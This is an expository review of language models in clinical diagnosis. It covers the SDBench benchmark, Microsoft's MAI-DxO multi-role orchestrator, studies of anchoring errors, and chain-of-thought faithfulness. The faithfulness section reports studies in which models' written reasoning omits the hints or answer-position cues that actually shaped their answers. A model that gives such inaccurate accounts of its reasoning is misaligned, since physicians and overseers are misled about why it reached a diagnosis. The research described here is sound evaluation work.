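To choose questions and tests well, a model needs a good differential diagnosis early in the work-up, when it has the least information about the patient. The study of 21 models that HealthDay reported on found that models are weak at this. Choosing tests was also the weakest stage in Chai and Zomorrodi's study.

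A test is worth ordering if its result could change what the physician does next. Suppose that of 1,000 breathless patients, 500 have pneumonia, 300 have a pulmonary embolism and 200 have heart failure. Suppose also that a blood test for inflammation is positive in 90% of the patients with pneumonia, 85% of those with an embolism and 80% of those with heart failure. The result shifts the probabilities, but pneumonia remains the most likely diagnosis whether the test is positive (450 patients, against 255 and 160) or negative (50, against 45 and 40).

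Now suppose that a scan detects every clot and never raises a false alarm. It identifies the 300 patients with a clot, and among the other 700 the physician is right about the 500 with pneumonia. That makes 800 correct diagnoses instead of 500. In general, if a test *t* has possible results *r*, and *d* stands for the possible diseases, the expected gain in accuracy is:

$$V(t) = \sum_r P(r)\, \max_d P(d \mid r) \;-\; \max_d P(d)$$

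This is 0 for the blood test and 0.30 for the scan. Dividing by the price of each test gives the gain per dollar. But the formula evaluates only the next test, and a test with no value by itself may be useful in combination with another. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, while a physician would spend more to avoid missing a clot than to avoid missing a mild infection.

Programs based on this kind of calculation are decades old. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to a 1968 system for kidney disease and reports that later ones reached expert level in pathology and trauma care. They never came into wide use, partly because experts had to supply the probability of each finding in each disease. A language model doesn't need to be given these probabilities, but it doesn't normally do the calculation. Nori and colleagues read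 through cases in which OpenAI's o3 model worked without an orchestrator, and found that it ordered tests that were reasonable for its current list of diagnoses rather than those that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar.

Unlike a model reading a complete case, a model that chooses its own questions and tests also has to decide when to stop. If it stops too early, it may commit to the first plausible disease. Stopping too late puts the patient through tests that can't change the diagnosis.

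Language models did poorly in early tests of sequential diagnosis. In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 and models built on it, using the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain from one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis. The models had to request the physical examination, laboratory results and scans. They did worse than when they received all the information at once, and even with all of it they did worse than physicians. They also often failed to follow diagnostic guidelines, and their answers changed with the order in which they received the information. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is weaker evidence of how well current models perform than of the added difficulty of having to request information.

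### How SDBench works

SDBench, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, contains 304 consecutive *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published between 2017 and 2025. The correct diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Nori and colleagues turned each case into a simulated consultation that begins with two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever, low blood oxygen, shadows on his lung images and an unusually high proportion of red blood cells.

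The diagnostic agent, which can be a model or a physician, can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Test orders must be specific, so the agent can request a complete blood count but not "blood work."

A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case, including the diagnosis, and answers each request. It follows rules written with physicians and reports findings without interpreting them. If a finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test that produces it.

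Agents often order tests that the original patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, so the agent could tell that it was on the wrong track. This also penalised reasonable work-ups that differed from the published one. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. For example, if the patient has scurvy and the agent orders a thyroid test that was never done, it will probably get a normal value.

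An invented result could also give the answer away, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results, and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. Finding no leaks in 508 replies is still compatible with leaks in up to about 0.6% of all replies. Physicians attempting the cases made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate as many as 8% of cases could contain a leak.

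When the agent commits to a diagnosis, a third model, the judge, scores it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and 4 means the agent found the main disease but missed a detail that wouldn't change the treatment much. An answer of "bacterial endocarditis" (an infection of the heart's lining) can therefore count as correct even if the published diagnosis also names the bacterium. Microsoft's own physicians independently scored 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's scores on only five. In four of those, they thought the scoring was too strict.

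### What a test costs

SDBench also adds up the price of each work-up. A program translates every test into a standard US billing code and looks up the code in a large health system's 2023 price list. Each physician visit adds $300, and any number of questions asked in a row count as one visit. Ordering tests ends the visit, so going back to ask more questions costs another $300.

Under these prices, twenty questions cost the same as one, and much less than many scans, so an agent can save money by questioning the patient thoroughly before it orders any tests. That is often good medicine, but in a busy clinic the physician's time isn't free. The prices also leave out waiting, discomfort and the risk of invasive tests, so a biopsy counts the same as a scan with the same price, even though a biopsy can injure the patient.

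The dollar figures don't include the cost of running the model, which was only about 15 cents per case with o3.

### Five roles and a case of scurvy

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors who discuss the case. One patient in the later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), GPT-5 without the orchestrator focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. It missed the correct diagnosis, scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C.

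"Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every finding. With this patient, nerve disease could reasonably come first because of the falls and weak legs, but the list could still include a disease that would explain the bruises and gum symptoms.

"Dr. Test-Chooser" picks the tests, up to three per round, that best separate the diseases on the list. A nerve function test might confirm that the nerves in the legs are damaged without showing why, whereas a vitamin C level would distinguish scurvy from the other explanations, whatever the result.

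"Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out findings that don't fit and proposing tests that could prove it wrong. For example, nerve disease might explain the weak legs but not the lost teeth. This role targets anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression.

"Dr. Stewardship" looks for less expensive tests that would give the same information and can veto expensive ones that are unlikely to help. "Dr. Checklist" checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. It commits only if its certainty is above a threshold.

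With the orchestrator, GPT-5 connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth to a diet with little fruit and an earlier gastric bypass, which can reduce nutrient absorption. It ordered a vitamin C level, which confirmed scurvy.

A case from the 2025 preprint shows how the same process can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, the model considered poisons available in the hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the work-up cost $795.

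The researchers picked both examples to illustrate the system, and neither shows which of the five roles led to the result. Nori and colleagues tested versions of the panel that could only ask questions, had a budget or ran several times, but they did not test it with any one role removed. Dr. Hypothesis's probabilities also come from the language model, as in Savage and colleagues' Bayesian prompt, so they may not follow Bayes' rule.

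A simpler prompt might achieve some of the same gains. The basic prompt included instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests, but didn't mention cost. The orchestrator's instructions were to save money, keep several hypotheses in mind and look for contrary evidence. Researchers would have to give the model the same instructions in one ordinary prompt, without roles or debate, to find out whether the panel itself matters.

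### Results in 2025 and 2026

The two versions of the study used the same kind of cases but different models. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) and 凤凰网 give the main figures from the *Science* paper.

| Set-up | 2025 preprint (o3) | 2026 *Science* paper (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with basic prompt | 78.6%, $7,850 | 78.9%, $8,409 |
| Orchestrator, no budget | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, about $5,430 |
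| Orchestrator, with a budget | 79.9%, $2,396 | 80.9%, $2,241 |
| Orchestrator, tighter budget | – | 79.6%, $1,303 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5%, $7,184 | – |
| Physicians without references | 19.9%, $2,963 | 22.3% |
| Physicians with references | – | 36.1%, $4,725 |

The orchestrator's effect on accuracy was small in both years. With it, GPT-5 diagnosed about 13 more of the 304 cases correctly, which could be chance if the orchestrator also got many cases wrong that GPT-5 alone had right. For o3, the gain was about ten cases, which was not statistically significant in the team's own paired test.

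The effect on cost was much larger. Without a budget, the orchestrator cut GPT-5's spending by 35%. When there is a budget, a separate call to the model estimates the price of each test and tracks the total, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing what they would cost. With the tightest budget, spending fell by 85% while accuracy stayed about the same as with the basic prompt (79.6% against 78.9%). Most of what GPT-5 ordered by itself therefore seems to have added little to accuracy.

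The last few percentage points of accuracy are expensive. For 1,000 such patients, lifting the tightest budget would cost about $4.1 million more and produce about 36 more correct diagnoses, at roughly $115,000 each. That could be worth it for a treatable disease that would otherwise kill the patient, but not for one that would soon become obvious anyway.

The best result in 2025 came from running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. This resembles self-consistency, but with a panel's judgment in place of a vote. It raised o3's accuracy to 85.5%, significantly better than the basic prompt. But the patient would need every test that any of the panels ordered, so the cost was almost as high as with o3 alone. Unlike voting over answers to a written case, which only takes more computing, drawing extra samples in sequential diagnosis can also mean more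 tests for the patient.

### How much the orchestrator adds to the lead over physicians

News coverage of the *Science* paper focused on the orchestrator's score of 83% against 36% for physicians. GPT-5 with a basic prompt was already 43 percentage points ahead of physicians, so the orchestrator added four points of the 47-point gap.

Part of the 43 points could come from higher spending rather than better reasoning, because GPT-5 with the basic prompt spent 78% more per case than the physicians with references. But spending can't explain the whole difference. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o with the same basic prompt got 49.3% of cases right, while the best physician got 41%, and it spent $2,745 per case, slightly less than the physicians did.

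The orchestrator matters more for some other models. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) gives results for two of them, and the table also includes GPT-5 and o3.

| Model | Basic prompt | With orchestrator | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 53% |
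| o3 (2025) | 78.6% | 81.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 20% |

The orchestrator accounted for about two-thirds of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over physicians who had references. It also helped in the 2025 study, where it added an average of 11 points across models from several companies. The gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Nori and colleagues had developed the system mainly with GPT-4.1, so it wasn't fitted to one company's latest model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with the orchestrator did worse than GPT-5 without it, so switching to GPT-5 would have helped more than adding the orchestrator.

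GPT-5.5 is an exception. Although newer than GPT-5, it scored seven points lower with the basic prompt but higher with the orchestrator. Its gain of about 15 points from the orchestrator is too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 may be as good as GPT-5 at diagnosis but worse at gathering information when the prompt gives little guidance. If so, orchestrators may be useful for more than just weak or old models.

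Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch, whose report Сизов follows, that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score. This is generally true but doesn't fully explain these figures. GPT-5.5 reached almost 87%, so GPT-5 with the orchestrator, at 83.2%, still had room to improve. The orchestrator also removed both fewer and a smaller share of GPT-5's errors. Perhaps GPT-5 and o3, as reasoning models, already do much of what the panel does.

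### Emergency cases

The *Science* paper also includes 325 cases of patients who came to hospital through an emergency department. These are presumably the same cases as a second set described in *SDBench*, the benchmark's website, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues took from MIMIC hospital records and which resemble discharge summaries. According to Antipov, the orchestrator with GPT-5 got 80.3% of them right, while physicians got 46.8%.

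Сизов reports that the orchestrator made little difference to accuracy or cost this time, so GPT-5 must have scored close to 80% without it. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with and without the orchestrator, at a similar cost. The whole lead over physicians on these patients therefore came from the underlying model.

A ceiling effect is again an incomplete explanation. GPT-5 started from about the same accuracy on the emergency cases as on the journal cases, where it gained four points, and GPT-5.5's score shows at least five more points were possible. The kind of case probably matters more. The journal chooses difficult, instructive cases, and many are difficult because an obvious diagnosis is wrong. A role that argues against the leading diagnosis will help most with these. Emergency patients are more likely to have the disease their symptoms suggest, and arguing against a correct first impression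 can't improve accuracy.

The lack of savings is harder to explain. If a basic prompt makes GPT-5 order too many tests, it should do so for emergency patients too. Their work-ups may be shorter, with fewer tests to cut, or their records may contain less detail, so the gatekeeper invents more of the results. The 35% savings apply to difficult journal cases, and a hospital shouldn't expect them with its ordinary patients.

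### Objections

The 21 physicians who took part in 2025 were generalists, mostly in primary care, who worked alone and spent about 12 minutes on each case. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to specialists, and a hospital team would discuss the hardest cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures for physicians a first approximation. They also ask whether a model with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. These limitations weaken the claim that the system outperforms doctors, but they don't affect the comparison of GPT-5 with and without the orchestrator.

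In 2025, the physicians also couldn't use search engines or any other outside source, because they might have found the answers in the published cases online. The *Science* paper partly answers this criticism by including physicians who could use reference works and the internet. They got 36.1% right, compared with 22.3% for those who couldn't. This 14-point gain is larger than what the orchestrator added to GPT-5.

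A more serious problem for the technique is that every patient in the journal cases had a disease, so SDBench can't measure how often a system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. In a clinic, many people with worrying symptoms turn out to have something harmless, and the right decision is often to stop testing. If a healthy person has seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. A system that keeps looking for an explanation could then order more tests to pursue a disease that isn't there. Dr. Stewardship might limit this by vetoing tests, and Dr. Challenger might make it worse by raising further possibilities, but the published experiments included no healthy patients to test this.

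The cases were also entirely text, so the model never had to examine anyone, read a scan or deal with a patient who gave vague or contradictory answers. The gatekeeper replies in clear clinical language, so it does some of the work a physician does at the bedside. The hand sanitiser case depended on a patient's honest answer to an embarrassing question, which a real patient may not give.

Some of the journal cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system, and most of these were published after the training data ended. The improvements were similar on those cases, so memorization is unlikely to explain them. The similar results also make it less likely that they overfitted the system to the other 248 cases, which were available during development.

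The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work at Microsoft and own shares in the company, Antipov reports, and no independent group has yet repeated the results. Microsoft has made repetition easier by publishing the benchmark code, the prompts for the gatekeeper and judge, and a basic diagnostic agent. Other researchers can obtain the hospital cases after completing training and accepting a data agreement, but they need a licence from the journal for the 304 difficult cases.

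### Hospital simulations and real patients

MIRA, which Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature* in June 2026, also had to gather its own information. It worked through 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV in a simulated hospital record system, with 88.9% accuracy. It used GPT-4o and o1-preview, both older than GPT-5. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and a system needs fewer well-chosen tests when it has so few diseases to tell apart. MIRA's higher score than MAI-DxO's on emergency cases therefore doesn't make it the better system.

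Ferber and colleagues also compared MIRA with ten physicians on 311 of the cases. This comparison helps show whether such a system could be useful in a hospital, but not what MIRA's tools and instructions added to the underlying models.

Google's AMIE, a conversational system for taking medical histories, has also talked to real patients. On October 9, 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston announced the results of a feasibility study in which 98 patients completed a conversation with AMIE and then a clinic visit. According to 凤凰网, AMIE asked patients about their symptoms and history, and they typed their answers at home while a physician supervised every conversation live. The doctor who later saw the patient could read the conversation or a summary.

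A study like this can show whether patients will answer a model's questions and whether physicians can supervise it safely. SDBench doesn't test either, because a model with perfect access to the facts plays the patient. But the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of any one technique. To measure how much AMIE's way of asking questions improves diagnosis, researchers would have to assign some patients to a simpler version of the same model, or to a fixed questionnaire, and compare the diagnoses.

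Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients who agree will receive their usual care and also talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The test will include people with minor complaints, whom the journal cases left out. As Сизов describes it, though, the comparison is again with physicians. If the researchers also ran the underlying model without the panel, they could learn whether the orchestrator improves diagnosis for real patients or whether the model does just as well without it, as in the simulated emergency cases.

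## Reasoning errors that remain, and whether written reasons can be trusted

Physicians and language models both tend to hold on to their first idea, so one role in Microsoft's orchestrator is to argue against the leading diagnosis. These errors remain common even in reasoning models, although step-by-step reasoning gives a model room to notice findings that don't fit. When researchers changed the decisive findings in cases that GPT-5 had diagnosed correctly, it still gave the old diagnosis about half the time. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal such errors to a physician, because models often leave out things that influenced their answers.

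### Three ways to reach a wrong diagnosis

Anchoring means sticking with a first impression. For example, a breathless woman might arrive with a referral note that reads "panic attack". She has one swollen calf and low blood oxygen, which together suggest a clot, but a physician who has anchored on panic explains both findings away.

Premature closure means ending the search once a diagnosis seems good enough. If an elderly man falls and breaks his wrist, a physician might set the bone and send him home without asking why he fell, and so miss a heart rhythm problem that made him faint.

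Relying on familiar patterns means treating a patient as the typical case they resemble. Drowsiness in someone who takes a blood thinner suggests bleeding in the brain, but that is a poor guess if the patient has just swallowed several sleeping pills. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual solution blocks a better one.

More reasoning could plausibly reduce anchoring and over-reliance on familiar patterns when the prompt already contains the conflicting finding. It is less likely to prevent premature closure, because the prompt may lack the fact needed, and the model would then have to request it.

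### Questions that defeat familiar patterns

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. The questions require only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have. They appear to be the ones Warner and colleagues later used under the name M-ARC.

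Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner but has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Others give too little information to justify acting, and 53 of the 100 questions include an option to find out more. A third group puts a measurement near a familiar cutoff, then adds context that makes the cutoff irrelevant. For example, an oxygen level that would ordinarily call for treatment may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease.

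Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. All the models received a chain-of-thought prompt, so the study can't show how they would have done if they had answered directly. Its closest test of trained reasoning is the comparison between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, but R1's two-point lead could easily be chance.

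Reasoning sometimes introduced a false claim that made the familiar action seem possible. In a question about blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1's answer followed the usual advice to repeat the measurement and included the false claim that special cuffs exist for taking it on the forehead. DeepSeek-R1's trace also contained the false premise that blood pressure can be measured there.

The questions are strange and physicians got a third of them wrong, so some of the official answers may be debatable. Kim and colleagues looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. Over 15 runs, R1 was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. They argue that flawed questions would have produced less consistent results. That argument is reasonable for ambiguous wording, but a wrong answer key would also make a model look consistently wrong. They also read the eight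 questions that both R1 and most physicians missed, and found no systematic flaws.

R1 scored 51% on those 20 questions, almost the same as its overall score, while the physicians scored 36% on them and 73% on the rest. Different questions therefore seem to have been hard for the model and the physicians, so a physician might catch errors like these, and a model might catch some of the physician's.

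All of these models are now old. In the 2026 Medmarks tests, the average M-ARC score was 36.8%, but many of the models tested were small, so the average is a poor guide to how the strongest ones do. A more useful comparison comes from gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that Warner and colleagues ran at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort improved scores on nearly every question set, and the two exceptions they name are PubMedQA and MedHALT-NOTA.

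MedHALT-NOTA replaces the correct option in a medical question with "none of the above", so a model that has memorized the answer can no longer choose it. More reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee improvement when the expected answer is missing. Perhaps the model uses the extra reasoning to justify one of the remaining options.

### The same patient with different findings

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, changes the patient's findings instead of the options. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in a pair might describe a breathless patient with signs of a panic attack. The second keeps most of the description but replaces the decisive findings, so that the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. A model that has settled on the familiar pattern will diagnose a panic attack both times.

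The table shows how often models got the original case right and, when they did, how they answered the altered case. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Original case right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Gave another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
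| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to ignore contrary evidence. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude did, but both switched to the right one equally often. When Claude failed, it was more likely than GPT-5 to name a third disease.

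The original cases were also less clear-cut than the design suggests. Chen and colleagues selected computer-generated patients whose two leading diagnoses differed in probability by less than half a percentage point. That helps explain why GPT-5 got only 54% right. Some altered cases may still be ambiguous, although four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96%.

Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. A pair entered the test only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the altered findings pointed to the new diagnosis, yet all three models often missed that diagnosis when they had to find it themselves. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models also failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge. It describes the failures as systematic, not random, so a vote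 over repeated answers would probably not correct them.

In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive finding in its reasoning. In 43%, it mentioned the finding but didn't analyse it enough, and in 22% it explained the finding away. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding, but all three figures add up to 100%, so the last two are probably shares of all errors.) Longer reasoning might reduce errors from too little analysis, but it could also lead the model to explain away more findings by giving it more room to defend its first idea.

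A more structured procedure did help. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B list possible diagnoses, summarise the findings separately, and then search the literature for evidence that would distinguish the diseases. The program scores each disease *d* by counting findings that match it, findings that conflict with it and expected findings that are absent, with a weight *w* for each count:

$$S(d) = w_m N_{\text{match}}(d) - w_c N_{\text{conflict}}(d) - w_s N_{\text{absent}}(d)$$

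The penalty for absent findings matters because almost any disease can explain a few of a patient's symptoms. With this procedure, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original cases rose from 40% to 55%. The model kept the old diagnosis in 38% of those pairs, down from 43%, and switched correctly in 36%, up from 29%. The procedure also uses retrieval and many more model calls, so the gain doesn't come from reasoning alone.

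Chen and colleagues then let the system learn from solved training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. Afterward it got 69% of the original cases right, but still switched correctly in only about 35% of those pairs. The training seems to have taught it more about the diseases in the test than about how to change its diagnosis.

Debate between copies of the model did not help. With two existing debate systems, Qwen3-32B kept the old diagnosis slightly less often, but it got only 30% to 32% of the original cases right and solved fewer complete pairs than it did alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the copies reinforced the impression they already shared.

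### Whether similar cases get similar reasoning

Expert physicians seem to organise their knowledge into reusable patterns, which let them approach similar patients in similar ways. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tested whether models do the same. Five models each diagnosed 50 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases with three prompts, which produced 750 reasoning traces. GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph whose points represent items such as findings and diagnoses, and whose links show which findings support, oppose or distinguish the diagnoses.

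In one of these graphs, the model initially gave a 60% probability to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It then considered the patient's nodules, enlarged lymph nodes and pattern of scarring, which didn't fit that diagnosis. It changed its diagnosis to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, with a probability of 65%.

Patel scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1. When the same model diagnosed two cases, the average was 0.475 if the cases came from the same clinical group and 0.472 if they came from different groups. Patel also compared the graphs of different models on the same case. Their similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong, so similarity did not indicate whether the diagnosis was correct.

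One prompt, for structured reflection, asked the model to summarise the problem, weigh the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and then defend or change it. This produced 33% more analysis of the features that distinguish one disease from another than a plain request for a differential did. It did not make reasoning about similar cases more consistent, and similarity fell slightly in four of the five models. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a good analysis of distinguishing features should depend on the patient. The prompt asked for this analysis, so the increase isn't by itself evidence of better diagnoses.

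The similarity score has a serious weakness. Patel found that about 89% of its value comes from the form of the graphs, such as the mix of different links, and only about 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. When Patel shuffled the labels at random, the graphs still scored 0.466. On a separate score for clinical content, similar cases overlapped slightly more than other cases, but the overlap was close to zero, and even two graphs of the same trace scored only 0.43.

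The clinical groups are also broad, and two patients with neurological diseases may have little else in common. Without graphs of physicians' reasoning on the same cases, nobody knows how similar an expert's graphs would be from case to case. The study is therefore weak evidence that models lack stable ways of reasoning, but better evidence that two explanations can look alike without sharing any clinical content.

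### Faithfulness and how to test it

All of these analyses use what a model wrote, which may differ from what determined its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the two agree. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider written reasoning faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a model can give a faithful account of bad reasoning. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, since a correct diagnosis can come with a false account of how the model reached it.

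Researchers usually test whether written reasons can be trusted by adding a hint to the prompt. They might run 100 cases as written, then again with the line "the referring doctor suspects pneumonia". If the answer changes to pneumonia in 40 cases and the written reasoning mentions the referring doctor in 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%. Researchers also need to rerun the original cases, because some answers change between runs without any hint.

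In an early version of this test, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put the correct option in the same position throughout the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

Reasoning models disclose hints more often than other models, but not reliably. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans used different hints and found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. Training a model to reason may therefore make its traces more faithful, but the result depends heavily on the test, given the gap between R1's two rates.

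MedGemma's preference for option A suggests that medical models are open to the same kind of influence. In the pesticide case, it named the right antidote but chose another drug. Unless the scoring program misread the output, the written reasoning can't have determined the answer in the way a reader would assume.

One likely reason for unfaithful traces is that a model does many computations in parallel but can write only one line of argument. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum from memorized patterns while another part worked on the exact calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

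Researchers can also delete or change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Patel cites a 2026 paper by Basu and Chakraborty that found many steps could be removed without changing the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would normally write, so the answer may change because the text is unusual and not because the edited step was important.

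### The case for trusting the trace

Barez and colleagues also cite a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Suppose the referring doctor's suspicion leads the model to look again at the patient's fever and cough, and those findings lead it to diagnose pneumonia. A trace that lists only the findings is incomplete, but everything in it is true and relevant.

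That distinction matters less to a physician than it might seem. If a model gives "pneumonia" as its diagnosis partly because the referring doctor did, but omits this from its written reasons, the physician may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. The diagnosis then looks better supported than it is, even if every written reason is a good one.

A stronger argument for trusting traces is that a model can't solve some problems without writing out the steps, so its answer has to depend on the trace. This would make traces more trustworthy for a long work-up than for an exam question that the model could answer immediately. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness varies with the task and that traces are useful for monitoring, but they object to treating a trace as an explanation without testing it.

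When chain-of-thought prompting improves an answer, the gain may not come from the content of the written reasoning. Models did not benefit when Wei and colleagues had them write rows of dots, but in later work that Barez and colleagues cite, models trained to use meaningless tokens did benefit from them. In other work, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

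Medical researchers often still rely on a model's written reasoning as an account of its internal computation. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% did this. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did, but that figure is a rough estimate because there were so few.

### What a physician can gain from reading it

A physician can check the stated facts against the record without knowing whether the trace is faithful, which can expose the unsupported claims that Wu and colleagues found in models' reasoning about hospital records. Medical knowledge also helps. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how users judge model reasoning, a model suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure. A physician who knows that extra fluid can overload a weak heart has reason to question that advice,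 however the model arrived at it.

A physician can also list the patient's abnormal results and look for any that the trace doesn't mention. In Chen and colleagues' test, this could have exposed about a third of GPT-5's errors, those in which the decisive finding never appeared. Software could help with the comparison. When Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs against their traces, 98.4% of the links were correct and the graphs included about 95% of the stated relationships.

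This checking is less useful if right answers often have flawed explanations too. Suppose a model diagnoses 780 of 1,000 patients correctly, and its explanations contain false logic as often as Savage and colleagues found for GPT-4 (65% for wrong answers, 18% for right ones). A physician who spots every flaw would find one in 143 of the 220 wrong answers and 140 of the 780 right ones. A diagnosis with a flawed explanation would therefore have about a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 22% for all the diagnoses. If the explanation had no flaw, the chance would still be 11%.

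The style of a trace is less informative than its content. Warner and colleagues found that reasoning models usually write more on questions they get wrong, probably because those questions are harder, so a long trace is a mild warning of error rather than a sign of thoroughness. Smooth reasoning isn't good evidence of a correct answer either. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's token probabilities shifted from one reasoning step to the next. The shifts clearly separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics but barely did on MedQA. The models had only seven billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

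Physicians may not catch a model's errors by reading its reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' study of rare blood diseases, o1's reasoning didn't help physicians notice when the correct disease was missing from its list, even though they could compare the model's diagnosis with their own earlier one.

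## Domain fine-tuning as a replacement, and what each option costs

Written reasoning, voting and tool use add cost and delay to every case, and checking the reasoning takes a physician's time. Domain fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on medical material, has not yet made models accurate enough to avoid this by answering directly. It often raises the exam scores of small and mid-sized models, but the most effective kinds teach the model to reason step by step, and tuned models can still gain from voting and calculators. The strongest general models also beat downloadable tuned models on most text questions. Tuning is most useful for narrow tasks with their own images or document formats.

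### Four kinds of medical training

In continued pretraining, developers keep training a general model to predict the next token, now on medical text such as journal articles and clinical guidelines. The model can learn facts and vocabulary this way, but it gets little practice at answering questions.

Fine-tuning on question–answer pairs gives it that practice. The model sees an exam question and learns to produce the right option or a short response. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces adds the steps in between, which a stronger model has usually written. With *q* for the question, *c* for the trace and *r* for the response, the two methods minimise different quantities:

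$$\text{pairs:}\;\; -\log p(r \mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{traces:}\;\; -\log p(c, r \mid q)$$

Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone makes the correct answer more likely immediately after the question. If the training examples also include the reasoning, fine-tuning makes that full reasoning more likely, so the model learns to write it out before answering.

In reinforcement learning on checkable medical answers, the model writes its own reasoning, and a program rewards it when the final answer is right.

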